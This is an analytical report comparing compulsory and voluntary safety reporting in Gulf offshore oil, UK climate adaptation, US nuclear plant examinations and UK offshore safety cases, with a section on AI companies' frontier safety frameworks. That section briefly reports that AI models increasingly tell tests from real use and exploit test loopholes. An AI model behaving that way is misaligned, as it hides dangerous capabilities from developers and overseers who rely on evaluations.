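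Voluntary reporting in the Gulf looks almost complete when measured by production. Twenty-two companies had agreed to share their full incident databases by May 2022. They included 16 operators that had produced about 92 per cent of the Gulf's oil and gas in 2020, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023).

However, production is a poor guide to where safety problems occur. The same work counts about 39 companies with producing leases at the end of 2021, so more than half of them were outside the voluntary scheme. More than 79 per cent of the valve failures that operators had to report in 2019 and 2020 were on low-production wells in shallow water. Smaller companies with older equipment and less money tend to run those wells. Auditors found an average of 11 safety management deficiencies at shallow-water operators and 5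 at deepwater ones. A scheme that covers nearly all oil production may therefore miss a large share of the safety problems, though a blowout on a high-pressure deepwater well would do much more damage.

The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body, runs an older voluntary programme with the same weakness. Its members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in 2024. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy points out that the non-members included Cox, which had by far the most violations in the industry that year. Cox is only one company, but a regulator who assumed that non-members resembled members would have been wrong about it.

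The compulsory reports have gaps too. Operators reported 225 valve failures in 2019 and 101 in 2020, but BTS estimated from other records, such as inspectors' citations, that they had failed to report almost 35 per cent in 2019 and more than 41 per cent in 2020. If BTS meant shares of all failures, including unreported ones, the true totals were around 345 and 170. Since some of the evidence came from the government's own inspection files, neglected paperwork seems a likelier explanation than concealment, but some operators may not have noticed a failure until an inspector pointed it out.

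The figures for blowout preventers are harder to interpret. In 2017, 18 of the 25 operators with rigs in the Gulf reported 1,129 failed components, according to The Maritime Executive's *GOM* (2018). The other seven may have had no failures, or may have had some and not reported them. The 18 that reported had drilled 90 per cent of the new wells, so the other seven were mostly small.

In a bad year, 41 per cent of the required reports were missing. BTS could calculate that share only because the rule defined what operators had to report and inspectors happened to look at the same valves. Nobody can make the equivalent calculation for near misses, so compulsory reporting may well be more complete than voluntary near-miss reporting, even with a gap that large.

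Federal rules require offshore managers to investigate anything that could have had serious consequences, but SafeOCS notes that they typically don't have to send the results to the regulator. The voluntary part of the scheme tries to obtain some of this information. It accepts reports of even minor events, such as a pressure-relief valve opening or an audit finding an overdue equipment test. In arguing for the programme, BTS said that such data expose risky conditions that companies had not discovered by analysing reportable accidents.

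Confidential reporting can delay what the regulator learns. Operators have 30 days to report a failed blowout preventer component and 120 days to investigate the cause. Those who use SafeOCS send this information to the statisticians rather than the regulator. In 2022 BSEE proposed to abolish that option so that it would get the reports sooner. The change would also let BSEE see which company had the problem, but it would remove the protection that was supposed to make companies frank.

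### Changing only the duty

In each of these comparisons, the required and voluntary reports cover different things. One offshore form avoids this problem because the same form was voluntary until it became compulsory in 2010. Companies use it to report their injuries, small spills and hours worked to the regulator each year. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) treats the figures from 2010 onwards as more complete and starts its charts there.

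That is decent evidence for the effect of a duty by itself, since the obligation changed but the depth of study required for a platform did not. BSEE gives no figure for how much was missing before. The National Academies note that companies' reports of hours worked had apparently been inconsistent or incomplete, and injury rates can't be calculated without those hours. The timing also weakens the comparison, because companies might have filed more carefully after the Deepwater Horizon disaster under any rule.

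The new duty took time to have its full effect. The companies that filed accounted for 84.5 per cent of production in 2010, 96.4 per cent in 2011, and at least 98 per cent each year since 2014.

Even nearly full coverage doesn't guarantee good data. One line of the form asked for "Recordables", and for years some companies entered all recordable injuries there while others left out the serious ones, which had their own line. BSEE didn't clarify this until 2018 and 2019. In 2019 BSEE also explained that soot, charring, melting or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire. The reported rate then rose from 0.045 fires per platform or rig in 2019 to 0.109 in 2024, and BSEE thinks the clarification probably contributed. In 2024, 64 per cent of the reported fires had no flame. Before 2019, an unknown number of similar events must have gone unreported because people didn't think of them as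 fires.

From 2017 the US federal government relied on safety self-assessments that automated-vehicle companies could choose to publish, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. The order was compulsory, but it also covered a different subject, crashes rather than how a company handles its hazards. If the public learned of more crashes after the order, that would not show that the self-assessments had been incomplete, because they were never meant to list crashes.

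### What AI companies promise to look for

AI developers have mostly reported on their hazards voluntarily. The main document is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published statement of how it assesses and addresses severe risks from its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish one, and twelve did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six others, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, did not keep the promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework.

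Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion could range from 0, for not mentioning the matter, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A company earned less for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

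The table gives the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues assigned and their scores for finding risks, which are the most relevant to what voluntary reports leave out.

| Company | Overall | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
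| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The twelve companies' median overall score was 18 per cent. A company could score 54 per cent by adopting the best commitment that any of them had already made on each point.

Companies scored worst on hazards that nobody has thought of yet. None scored above 10 per cent for committing to a process that would find new kinds of risk. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar areas, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and most don't explain why they leave others out. Cohere was candid about its reasons. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considered the research on these immature. That reasoning may be right, but the framework gives outsiders no assurance that anyone at Cohere is looking for these hazards. If one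 of them is real, it may be missing from Cohere's reports because the company doesn't know about it.

Other information was missing because a company did not publish it. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and its own judgement of the risks. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, of August 2025, had no such thresholds. Companies can revise their voluntary commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that several had weakened theirs without a clear justification.

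The scores have important limits. They measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it let people attack a model freely to see what faults they could find. Its framework doesn't commit it to continuing this, and an outsider can't tell whether it stopped. The scores also don't measure the quality of a commitment, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

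Other raters have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Those two also count work such as published safety research, while Stelling and colleagues assess only frameworks, in which Meta's commitments were more explicit. A company's rank therefore matters less than the overall weakness of the companies' written commitments, although that finding also depends on a benchmark that SaferAI describes as aspirational.

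None of these studies compares a voluntary framework with a compulsory one of the same depth, so they can't isolate the effect of a legal duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law, while most remain voluntary.

They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so even a frank developer can miss a dangerous capability before release.

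## Do operators report more when the same study is compelled?

American offshore operators filed more complete safety returns after a voluntary form became compulsory. Britain did the reverse with climate risk. Its government first required infrastructure operators to study how climate change would affect them, then made the next three rounds of reports voluntary. Because the subject and many of the operators stayed the same, this is close to a direct test of what a legal duty adds, although several other things changed too.

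Ministers issue the orders under the Adaptation Reporting Power in the Climate Change Act 2008. The government added this power by amendment while Parliament was debating the bill, according to *Adaptation Reporting Power and Wider Reporting Landscape Synthesis* (Brisley, Jones and colleagues, 2025). A minister can direct an operator to report how climate change affects its work now and in future, what it plans to do about this and by when, and its progress on earlier plans. The power covers bodies with public functions and "statutory undertakers", a legal category that includes railways, ports, airports and water companies. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) runs the scheme.

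### From orders to invitations

Defra's *Impact Assessment on the 2013 Strategy for exercising the Adaptation Reporting Power* (2013) counts 103 organisations in the first round, most of which were ordered to report. A few volunteered, mainly national parks that wanted to set an example. Some private companies, including telecommunications firms and large food retailers, were invited to report rather than ordered to, and declined.

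The figures for later rounds come from Defra's *Strategy for the Fifth Round of Climate Adaptation Reporting* (2026), a consultation paper.

| Round | Basis | Number reporting | What Defra wanted from those who had reported before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2009–2012) | Orders, plus a few volunteers | 103 organisations | Nobody had |
| 2 (2013–2016) | Invitation | Fewer than in round one, and roughly level with round three | A "light touch" progress update |
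| 3 (2018–2021) | Invitation | 59 reports | A report using new templates |
| 4 (2023–2024) | Invitation | 83 reports, plus 18 from a local government pilot | Mainly what had changed since round three |

Part of the fall from 103 reports to 59 is due to mergers and joint reporting rather than to dropping the orders. In 2013 Defra expected these changes to reduce the number to 90 even if it ordered all the operators to report again. For instance, the nine electricity generators under orders in round one had agreed to send a single update for the whole sector, which would count as one report.

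One estimate isolates the effect of the duty to report, but it is only a forecast. Before round two, Defra officials compared ordering a set of organisations to report with inviting the same set to do so. They expected 99 reports under orders (90 updates and 9 from newcomers) and 74 to 77 with invitations (68 updates and 6 to 9 from newcomers). They therefore expected orders to add 22 to 25 reports, nearly a quarter of the 99. Defra based its figures on conversations with the organisations and assumed that all of them would comply with an order. If round two produced roughly as many reports as round three's 59, the invitations brought in fewer than officials had expected.

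### Why the count rose again

Reports then rose by 40 per cent between rounds three and four, although no orders were issued. Defra takes this as a sign that compulsion isn't the only driver of reporting. That is true, but the rise is weak evidence of how willing operators were.

The Climate Change Committee (CCC), which advises the government, evaluated round three in *Understanding climate risks to UK infrastructure* and found that around 80 per cent of the organisations Defra invited sent in a report. Defra received 59 reports, so it must have invited about 74 organisations. In round four it invited 103 (the match with round one is a coincidence) and got 83 reports, or 81 per cent. The response rate hardly changed, so Defra received more reports mostly because it asked more organisations. Six of the 24 extra reports came from regulators, which sent 15 in round four and 9 in round three.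 A regulator typically summarises the risks in its industry rather than studying a system of its own.

In the local government pilot, Defra invited 42 local authorities with no history of reporting, and 18 of them (43 per cent) reported. Many of the others said they lacked the money or staff, so the low rate doesn't show that councils were hiding problems. But the 80 per cent response from established sectors is a poor guide to how many organisations would respond if a regulator invited them to report for the first time.

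CCC lists the missing fifth in round three as six port authorities, five water-sector organisations, three regulators, two heritage bodies, an airport and a rail operator. A correction removes three names from the underlying list, including a water company that had in fact reported, so some of these figures may be slightly high. About half of the absentees had reported in an earlier round, so they knew how to do the work but had stopped sending it in. We would expect this if some operators report only under pressure, but staff turnover or invitations sent to the wrong person could also explain it.

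### Volunteers who had once been conscripts

The later rounds were legally voluntary. About a quarter of all the organisations that have ever reported did so in all four rounds, and many of these had been ordered to report in the first. Defra concedes that an order seems to be a useful first step towards regular voluntary reporting. If so, some of the later reports are a delayed effect of the first-round orders, and comparing the rounds understates the effect of compulsion.

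Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2023), which covers a consultation before round four, records that many respondents had treated reporting as mandatory in every round, including the voluntary ones. An operator that believes it has to report, or thinks it unwise to refuse a ministry, is a poor example of a voluntary reporter.

Other laws also complicate the comparison. Water companies must consider the climate when they plan their supplies, and energy networks must give their regulator an adaptation strategy when it sets their prices. Around half of the private companies in the scheme must also disclose climate risks in their annual reports. Inviting these operators to report, instead of compelling them, removes only the duty to report, because other rules already make them study much of the subject. The response to invitations might be weaker in an industry where nobody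 had to do the study.

### A hundred and sixteen more organisations, with less detail

The number of organisations that report through a trade association rose from 23 in round one to 139 in round four, growing much faster than the number of reports. Counting these, more than 200 organisations now take part in voluntary reporting, far more than in the round of orders.

But a joint report usually studies each member in less depth. Defra acknowledges that such reports often leave out the details of particular assets and services. A report for a whole sector might establish that substations are vulnerable to flooding without identifying which ones. Joint reports can still be a sensible choice because they let industries made up of many small firms take part, and they can reveal weaknesses in how firms depend on one another, which a single firm may not see.

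The cost figures support the same conclusion. In round four, the median cost was £10,000 for a joint report and £6,100 for an individual one. If a joint report covered twenty firms, a number invented for illustration, it would represent about £500 of work for each. Any plausible number of firms gives a sum too small to pay for a close look at a firm's flood defences.

The Act doesn't let ministers give orders to trade associations, so ministers can't compel one to write a fuller report. They can order any members covered by the Act to report, separately or jointly.

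### Was it the same study?

The task changed between rounds, even for an operator that reported alone each time. In round one, organisations worked from statutory guidance, which some found too prescriptive. For round two, Defra published no guidance of its own and referred organisations to the Environment Agency's. It produced templates for round three. For round four, it issued fuller guidance in line with an international standard but allowed only a year for the work.

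The clearest sign of a change in depth is the cost of the reports. The median cost in round one was £29,561, although only 22 of the 103 organisations supplied a figure. *Value for Money Evaluation of Adaptation Reporting Power 4 (ARP4)* (Tozer, Berthiaume and Hollier, 2025) surveyed reporting organisations for round four, and Defra gives the median from the 43 that answered as £6,400. That is just over a fifth of the round-one figure, not adjusted for inflation.

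Most operators were updating an assessment they already had, so we can't conclude that they do a fifth of the work when nobody forces them. One transport organisation told Brisley and colleagues that round four was "just a light touch update". Using consultants also made a large difference to the cost, with a median of £43,000 for organisations that brought in outside help and £5,100 for those that didn't. The most expensive report in the round-one survey cost £230,000 and was voluntary. Defra admits that the range of costs is hard to explain.

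The legal duty and the depth of the study changed at about the same time. The number of reports still gives some evidence about the duty's effect, since even a brief update counts as a report. An operator that did less in round two may have done so because reporting was voluntary or because Defra had asked for less, so the quality of the reports is almost no evidence about the duty.

### Whether orders make operators look

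The best evidence that orders can lead operators to report hazards comes from the operators' accounts of round one. Scottish Power Energy Networks, an electricity distributor, told Defra that it had not considered climate risk before the order, and that its report was the start of doing so more formally. The order seems to have caused the study in this case.

The Port of London Authority reports that its managers had assumed the main dangers lay in the lower reaches of the tidal Thames, towards the sea. When they worked through the forecasts together in a workshop, they found that by far the most serious risks were upstream, and the authority changed where it planned to concentrate its efforts. This doesn't show that the authority needed to be ordered to do the study, because a voluntary workshop would have produced the same result.

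Both accounts went to evaluators working for the ministry that had asked for the reports. Defra warns about the opposite bias, that organisations may not want to admit they were unprepared. Scottish Power's admission was unflattering, which makes it fairly credible. Voluntary rounds have also prompted some new thinking. In round four, 72 per cent of the organisations surveyed said the process had raised their staff's awareness of climate risk.

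The main evidence on the quality of reports across the rounds is the review by Brisley and colleagues at the research company Ipsos. They read the earlier documents and interviewed people from 18 organisations (ten reporting bodies, the rest regulators or parts of government). They also closely compared the reports that four organisations had sent in all four rounds. According to Defra, most of the four kept much the same approach and improved gradually. The review concludes that compulsion wouldn't necessarily make quality more even, because quality depends heavily on how the process works and how capable the organisation is.

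That is a reasonable conclusion about consistency, but four organisations are too few to establish what effect orders have. These four also reported every time, so they needed no order after the first, while the argument for compulsion concerns organisations that dropped out. And if practice steadily improves reports, quality can rise after the orders stop even if the orders had been helping.

### The dispute over bringing orders back

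The Climate Change Committee argues for compulsory reporting mainly because it would improve coverage. In *Climate risk to UK infrastructure*, its infrastructure lead, Cara Labuschagne, argues that a mandatory requirement would help close the gaps left by the one in five organisations that did not report. She is partly concerned that one infrastructure failure can cause others. If a storm cuts the power supply to a water company, the company's careful study of its own risks may not be much use, and nobody can trace that risk if the electricity firm has not reported. She also praises the voluntary reports of round three, most of which used the latest climate projections and included a plan.

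Defra says the evidence that compulsion would improve participation is "not clear-cut", and that no evidence confirms it would improve quality. Both statements are fair, but nobody has run a comparison that could detect an improvement in quality, so the lack of evidence is only a slight reason to doubt that compulsion would improve it.

In 2013 Defra gave a more theoretical reason for relying on invitations. It argued that an organisation that chooses to report must think the benefits exceed the costs, so voluntary reporting avoids useless paperwork, whereas orders may encourage box-ticking. But the organisation weighs only its own benefits. Defra warned in the same document that some operators may neglect climate risks because they expect the government to pay for the damage, and those operators could rationally decline an invitation at the public's expense.

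Energy UK, the energy trade association, raises more practical objections in its *Strategy for the Fifth Round of Climate Adaptation Reporting*, a reply to the 2026 consultation of the same title. It says that the goals of mandatory reporting are unclear and that the government should first explain why it would make a material difference to the quantity and quality of the information. It also objects to duplicating work for different regulators. Its members would be among the companies required to report, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it makes a useful point about non-reporting. Some organisations haven't told Defra which of their specialists to contact, and Energy UK suggests keeping a database of the right people. If invitations aren't reaching those people, the database would recover some reports without a new duty to report.

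Operators as a group are less hostile to mandatory reporting than this suggests. In the 2023 consultation, 33 of 68 responses favoured it, at least in principle, 16 favoured voluntary reporting and 19 were undecided or took no view. Of the 39 responses from existing reporters, 14 favoured mandatory reporting and 12 did not. Some respondents told Defra that mandatory reporting would give more influence to the staff who work on adaptation and help them get resources. Others feared disclosing commercially sensitive information or taking staff away from more important work.

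The cost of reporting looks modest for these organisations. Twenty of those invited in round four did not report. Defra estimates that each report in the next round will cost £7,500, so twenty reports would cost £150,000 in total. Even at the round-one median, the total would be under £600,000. Acting on the findings could cost far more, which may better explain any reluctance to report.

### The fifth round

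For the fifth round, Defra proposes to order some organisations to report and keep inviting the rest. It could order reports from organisations that ignored their invitation in round four, those that would be reporting for the first time, and providers of critical national infrastructure that reported individually in round one but not since. Large electricity generators and the biggest telecommunications companies would have to report individually rather than through a trade association. Energy UK tentatively supports individual reports from large generators, provided they remain voluntary, but warns that they may be as general as before unless the guidance specifies the detail required.

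Defra also suggested milder forms of pressure, such as a badge for organisations that report and a published list of those that were invited to report but didn't.

The consultation ran from 25 March to 20 May 2026, according to Defra's *Consultation on the Fifth Round of the Climate Adaptation Reporting Power* (2026), and the ministry planned to lay the final strategy before Parliament that summer. After the consultation closed, Defra's *Climate adaptation reporting* (2026) listed its status as "analysing your feedback". Defra had posted no outcome by early July 2026, so the orders were still a proposal.

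If the orders go ahead, the number of reports will probably rise, but comparing their quality with that of the voluntary ones would be misleading, because the orders would go largely to organisations that were reluctant or new to the work. A size threshold, which Defra says it may set for the energy and telecommunications companies that have to report individually, would allow a better test. Companies just above the threshold would be ordered to report, while similar companies just below it would not. If both groups had the same guidance and deadline, a difference between their reports could fairly be attributed to the duty to report.

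## What have compelled studies found, and did safety improve?

Counts of reports, like Defra's, show whether operators took part, but not whether anyone is safer. A compelled study makes people safer only if it finds a hazard that nobody was already dealing with, somebody fixes the hazard, and less harm follows. There is plenty of evidence that compelled studies find such hazards, less that the hazards get fixed, and very little that harm then falls. Most of this evidence comes from American nuclear plants and British oil platforms, where operators had to do the studies, so there is no group of volunteers to compare them with.

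### Few vulnerabilities, many improvements

In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told nuclear companies to examine their plants for "vulnerabilities" to severe accidents. Neither its letter nor the guidance that followed defined the word, so companies used their own definitions. *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, found that only 20 per cent of the plants explicitly reported a vulnerability. Most companies still listed improvements for problems they hadn't called vulnerabilities.

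Companies had some reason to avoid the word "vulnerability", because it suggests a problem that a regulator should act on, while "improvement" suggests good management. Other companies may have used a stricter definition of vulnerability. The number of declared vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of what the studies found.

In June 1991 the Commission began a second round, asking for studies of hazards it had left out of the first: earthquakes, fires, high winds, external floods, and accidents at nearby factories or on nearby transport routes. It excluded sabotage and terrorism. The companies sent in 70 submittals covering every operating plant. The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), the final account of the results, came out almost eleven years after the request.

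| Hazard | Who reported a vulnerability | Who made or proposed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents starting inside the plant (first round) | 20% of plants | Most companies |
| Earthquakes | A few companies | 70% of plants |
| Fires | Two companies | Over 60% of companies |
| Wind, floods and other external events | Nobody | 34 of 70 submittals |

Companies called only a few earthquake problems "vulnerabilities", and these were comparable to problems that other companies called "outliers" or "anomalies". The number of improvements is therefore a better measure of what the studies found, but it is crude because tightening a bolt and rerouting a safety cable can each count as one improvement.

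### Walking round the plant

A company could study earthquakes in two ways. One was a probabilistic risk assessment, which for earthquakes combines estimates of how often the ground will shake at each strength with estimates of how likely each part of the plant is to fail at that strength. For example, using invented numbers, if violent shaking hits a site once in 10,000 years and has a one-in-four chance of tearing loose the plant's emergency batteries, the site would lose its batteries this way once in 40,000 years. The analyst repeats the calculation for other parts and other strengths of shaking, then combines the failures as in any other probabilistic risk assessment.

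The other method, a *seismic margins assessment*, does not account for how often earthquakes happen. Engineers choose two sets of equipment, either of which could shut the plant down safely, and estimate the strongest shaking that each would almost certainly survive. Among the more thorough submittals, 36 used this method, and 14 of those reported that the plant could withstand a ground acceleration of at least 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The lowest figure was 0.12 g.

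Both methods included a detailed walk through the plant to look for weaknesses, which the NRC considers the common feature of every acceptable study. Engineers found unsecured gas bottles, ladders and scaffolding, loose or missing bolts, and block walls that could collapse onto safety equipment. Most of the improvements were cheap. Among the plants that proposed improvements, 84 per cent proposed changes to hardware, often new or stronger anchors, about 60 per cent proposed better maintenance and housekeeping, and about 20 per cent proposed new procedures or training.

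This fits poorly with the economic theory that an order will mainly reveal hazards that look expensive to fix. Restraining a gas bottle costs very little, yet plants had run for years without doing so. Perhaps no one had been responsible for considering what an earthquake would do to one.

The theory may still be right about hazards that are expensive to fix. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked companies to look for vulnerabilities and cost-effective ways to reduce them. A company that found a problem with no cheap fix could conclude that no improvement was needed, so its list of improvements would look cheap even if the study had found expensive problems.

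The Commission also cut back the earthquake studies while they were under way. In 1994 experts lowered their estimates of how often strong earthquakes would hit the central and eastern United States, and the industry's trade association argued for simpler studies at most plants in the middle category of risk. According to the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1995), operators of those plants no longer had to assess the strength of the reactor's internal parts or soil failure underneath. They still had to walk through the plant and check the parts that past studies had found to be weak, such as certain electrical relays, block walls and flat-bottomed tanks.

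That was a reasonable way to save money, since block walls were a common weakness. But the soil mattered at a few sites, where companies found that strong shaking might turn it to liquid and contribute to an accident. About a decade after the low estimates of the mid-1990s, NRC staff reviewed applications for new reactor sites, with the help of a 2004 draft from the US Geological Survey, and found that the apparent earthquake hazard at existing plants in the region had risen again. The examinations were still useful, because staff had relied on them to judge those plants' designs adequate. But a single examination using the mid-1990s estimates had not permanently settled a plant's earthquake risk.

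### What the fire studies added

Only two companies reported fire vulnerabilities, one at the Quad Cities plant and the other at Millstone 2. At Quad Cities, the first analysis found that a large fire in the turbine building could damage cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown. The company then did a more detailed analysis and concluded that the vulnerabilities didn't exist, because the first analysis had given too little credit to existing equipment and to what the operators could do in a fire. It improved the plant anyway, and counted some of the improvements in the second analysis. At Millstone 2, the company rerouted control cables through the turbine building.

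The Quad Cities case shows that a deeper study can remove hazards from the list as well as add them, so a study with more findings isn't necessarily better.

Companies listed about 240 fire improvements in all. Around 60 per cent were changes to procedures, such as limits on flammable materials or extra training for the fire brigade. The rest were physical changes, such as moving critical cables or upgrading fire barriers.

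In about a quarter of the second-round submittals, companies estimated that fires were more likely to damage the core than all the internal accidents studied in the first round combined. At those plants, the first round alone would have left out the larger part of the risk. Both rounds were compulsory, so the difference is due to their scope and not to the legal duty.

The fire estimates are uncertain. They ranged from one core-damaging fire in 5,000 years to one in 25 million, and many companies told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they had little confidence in theirs. The spread reflects both real differences between plants and different assumptions about, for instance, how an electrical panel burns. For a fire in the main control room, the estimate depended heavily on whether staff could shut the reactor down from elsewhere after abandoning the room. An NRC advisory committee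 agreed that the probabilities companies had used for human actions had no strong technical basis. The finding that fire matters is fairly reliable, because so many plants reached it independently, but the ranking of one plant against another is much less reliable.

### The doors at Salem

Most companies studied floods and storms in less depth. The Commission's guidance let a company stop early if it showed that its plant met the Commission's 1975 design criteria and then walked through the plant to check for anything unusual. If the plant fell short of the criteria, the company had to calculate the risk or show that the hazard was rare enough to ignore. For floods, 58 of the 70 submittals relied on the 1975 criteria and 12 on some form of probabilistic calculation, according to the NRC's *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*.

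The most striking result came from the Salem plant, where the operator improved the seals at the doors between two buildings to keep out floodwater. Like the weakness at the invented pumping station, this one would have caused no trouble until a flood. The operator estimated that the improvement cut the yearly chance of core damage from external events from about one in 10,000 to about one in 10 million. The first figure is a hundred times the threshold below which the guidance let companies dismiss such a hazard.

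Yet no company, including Salem's, reported any vulnerability to floods or storms. A regulator that counted vulnerabilities would have missed a thousandfold fall in risk, though that figure comes from the company and the Commission didn't verify it.

Comparing the 12 plants that did calculations in their flood studies with the 58 that didn't would overstate how much the deeper analysis added. The comparison is possible because every plant was under the same duty and the NRC published each plant's method alongside its improvements. But companies had to go beyond the 1975 criteria mainly when their plants failed to meet them, and those plants probably had more to improve in the first place.

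One wind study shows how much a shallow analysis could leave out. The company at first dismissed winds of between 108 and 125 miles an hour. After the regulator's reviewers questioned its work, it looked again and found that such winds could cut off all the plant's alternating-current power. It then quadrupled its estimate of the risk of core damage from wind, to eight in a million per year. The second look changed the answer, since the company was under an order to study wind both times.

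### Proposed and carried out

It is less certain that finding a hazard leads to fixing it. The NRC concluded that over 90 per cent of the companies had made or proposed improvements in response to the second round. That figure includes companies that had finished the work when they wrote to the regulator and others that had only proposed a change, sometimes without firmly committing to it.

Companies listed 64 improvements for wind, floods and other external events, including 32 for floods and 17 for high winds. The NRC didn't know how many the companies had carried out, but thought the number was probably somewhat below 64. The list itself is a little uncertain, because it includes five improvements for accidents on transport routes or at nearby facilities and ten for other hazards, while the general conclusions of the same work report none for either.

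This uncertainty affects the main reassurance from the earthquake studies. The regulator found that no plant's strength, as measured by a margins assessment, was less than it needed to survive the earthquake it had been designed for. But this finding took proposed improvements into account, so for any plant that needed them, it depended on the company following through on its intention to make them.

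Most companies also didn't calculate how much their changes reduced the risk. That is understandable for a fix like tightening a loose bolt, which costs less than analysing it. But without those calculations, nobody can add up the improvements to estimate how much safer the plants became, and Salem's estimate can't be applied to the others.

### Thirteen platforms

In its 1995 evaluation of Britain's offshore safety case regime, the Health and Safety Executive reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". The reduction, about 70 per cent, was a prediction. Officials took it from 13 safety cases in which operators had estimated the risk to each worker before and after a programme of planned repairs.

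For example, a steel platform that started up in 1978 had 155 people on board, which officials doubled to 310 to include those on leave ashore. The operator estimated each person's yearly risk of being killed at 3.9 in 1,000 before the repairs and 0.83 in 1,000 afterwards. Multiplying by 310 gives about 1.2 expected deaths a year before the repairs and 0.26 after. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19.

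Three old platforms, including that one, accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. The published figures imply that expected deaths on the other ten would fall by a little more than half. But no improvement was predicted for the installation where each worker faced the highest risk, at 5.2 in 1,000. It was a small platform, normally unmanned and with only seven people aboard when in use, so it barely affected the total.

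The 13 installations behind the starting figure had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce. If the rest of the industry had been equally dangerous, it would have been losing 50 workers a year, the equivalent of a Piper Alpha every three or four years. British waters had seen only one disaster on that scale. Either the 13 were much more dangerous than average or the operators' calculations were pessimistic. Officials had not formally tested how representative the installations were.

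The Health and Safety Executive argued that comparing the figures from before and after the repairs removes many of the errors, because the same error tends to appear in both. For example, if an operator assumes twice as many gas leaks as there really are, both figures double and the percentage fall stays the same. But if the operator is too optimistic about the repairs, the comparison doesn't remove the error, because it appears only in the second figure. An operator seeking the regulator's acceptance has an obvious reason to be optimistic about its repairs.

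The regulator's own review of the cases also led to changes. By the end of March 1995 its staff had sent operators 588 formal notes of concern and had settled 545. Thirteen were of the most serious kind, which an operator had to resolve before the regulator would accept its case. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig couldn't show that the risk to the crew was tolerable and hadn't committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain, which made British waters safer but may just have moved the danger elsewhere.

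These are actual changes to equipment, so they are better evidence than the 70 per cent figure. They also show that some operators completed the compulsory study but left a problem in place until somebody checked.

### What it cost

The costs are much better known than the benefits. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen collected figures from 16 oil companies and three drilling companies and scaled them up to the whole industry. They estimated that the safety case regulations had cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at 1995 prices. This was about half of what the industry had spent since 1988 in response to Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry. The regulator's economists had predicted a cost of £1.2 billion to £2 billion.

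Against this, the economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years. Most of that, between £1.5 billion and £3.5 billion, was to come from fewer ordinary accidents as companies managed safety better. The forecast assumed that better management would reduce accidents by 5 to 10 per cent a year for five years and by half that rate for the next five, a total fall of between a third and a little over a half. The economists thought this "easily achievable", but they had assumed the reduction, so the forecast isn't evidence that the regulations achieved it.

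By 1995 companies had identified only small financial benefits, though all of them told the researchers there were considerable benefits they couldn't quantify. Of the 1,102 workers who filled in a questionnaire, most of them at heliports on their way out to work, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. But more than one in five thought the regulator wrote the safety cases. Although this confidence is worth having, it doesn't measure safety, and workers who are confident for the wrong reason might even be less careful.

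### What would have happened anyway

Some of the improvements would have happened without the studies. One nuclear plant's list of improvements included new emergency procedures based on lessons from Hurricane Andrew. Another plant had added a diesel generator before its study began, and listed it because it reduced the risk from earthquakes, fires and storms. But such cases seem to be a small minority. For wind, floods and other external events, plants made fewer than five of the 64 improvements before the study.

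The overlap with other government programmes is larger. The Commission was already running a programme on whether equipment in older plants could withstand earthquakes, and many of the changes prompted by the new studies resembled changes made under that programme. Companies also found and dealt with many weak relays through the older programme. The new studies weren't redundant, because they covered more equipment, but some of their findings would have come to light anyway through another regulatory programme, not through the companies' own initiative.

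Prescriptive rules may have removed much of the danger before the studies started. The NRC found that older plants had roughly the same estimated earthquake risk as newer ones, even though the older plants were built to weaker standards. It took this as a sign that earlier programmes to upgrade them had worked. If so, the studies found mostly small problems because the regulator had already ordered companies to fix many of the large ones.

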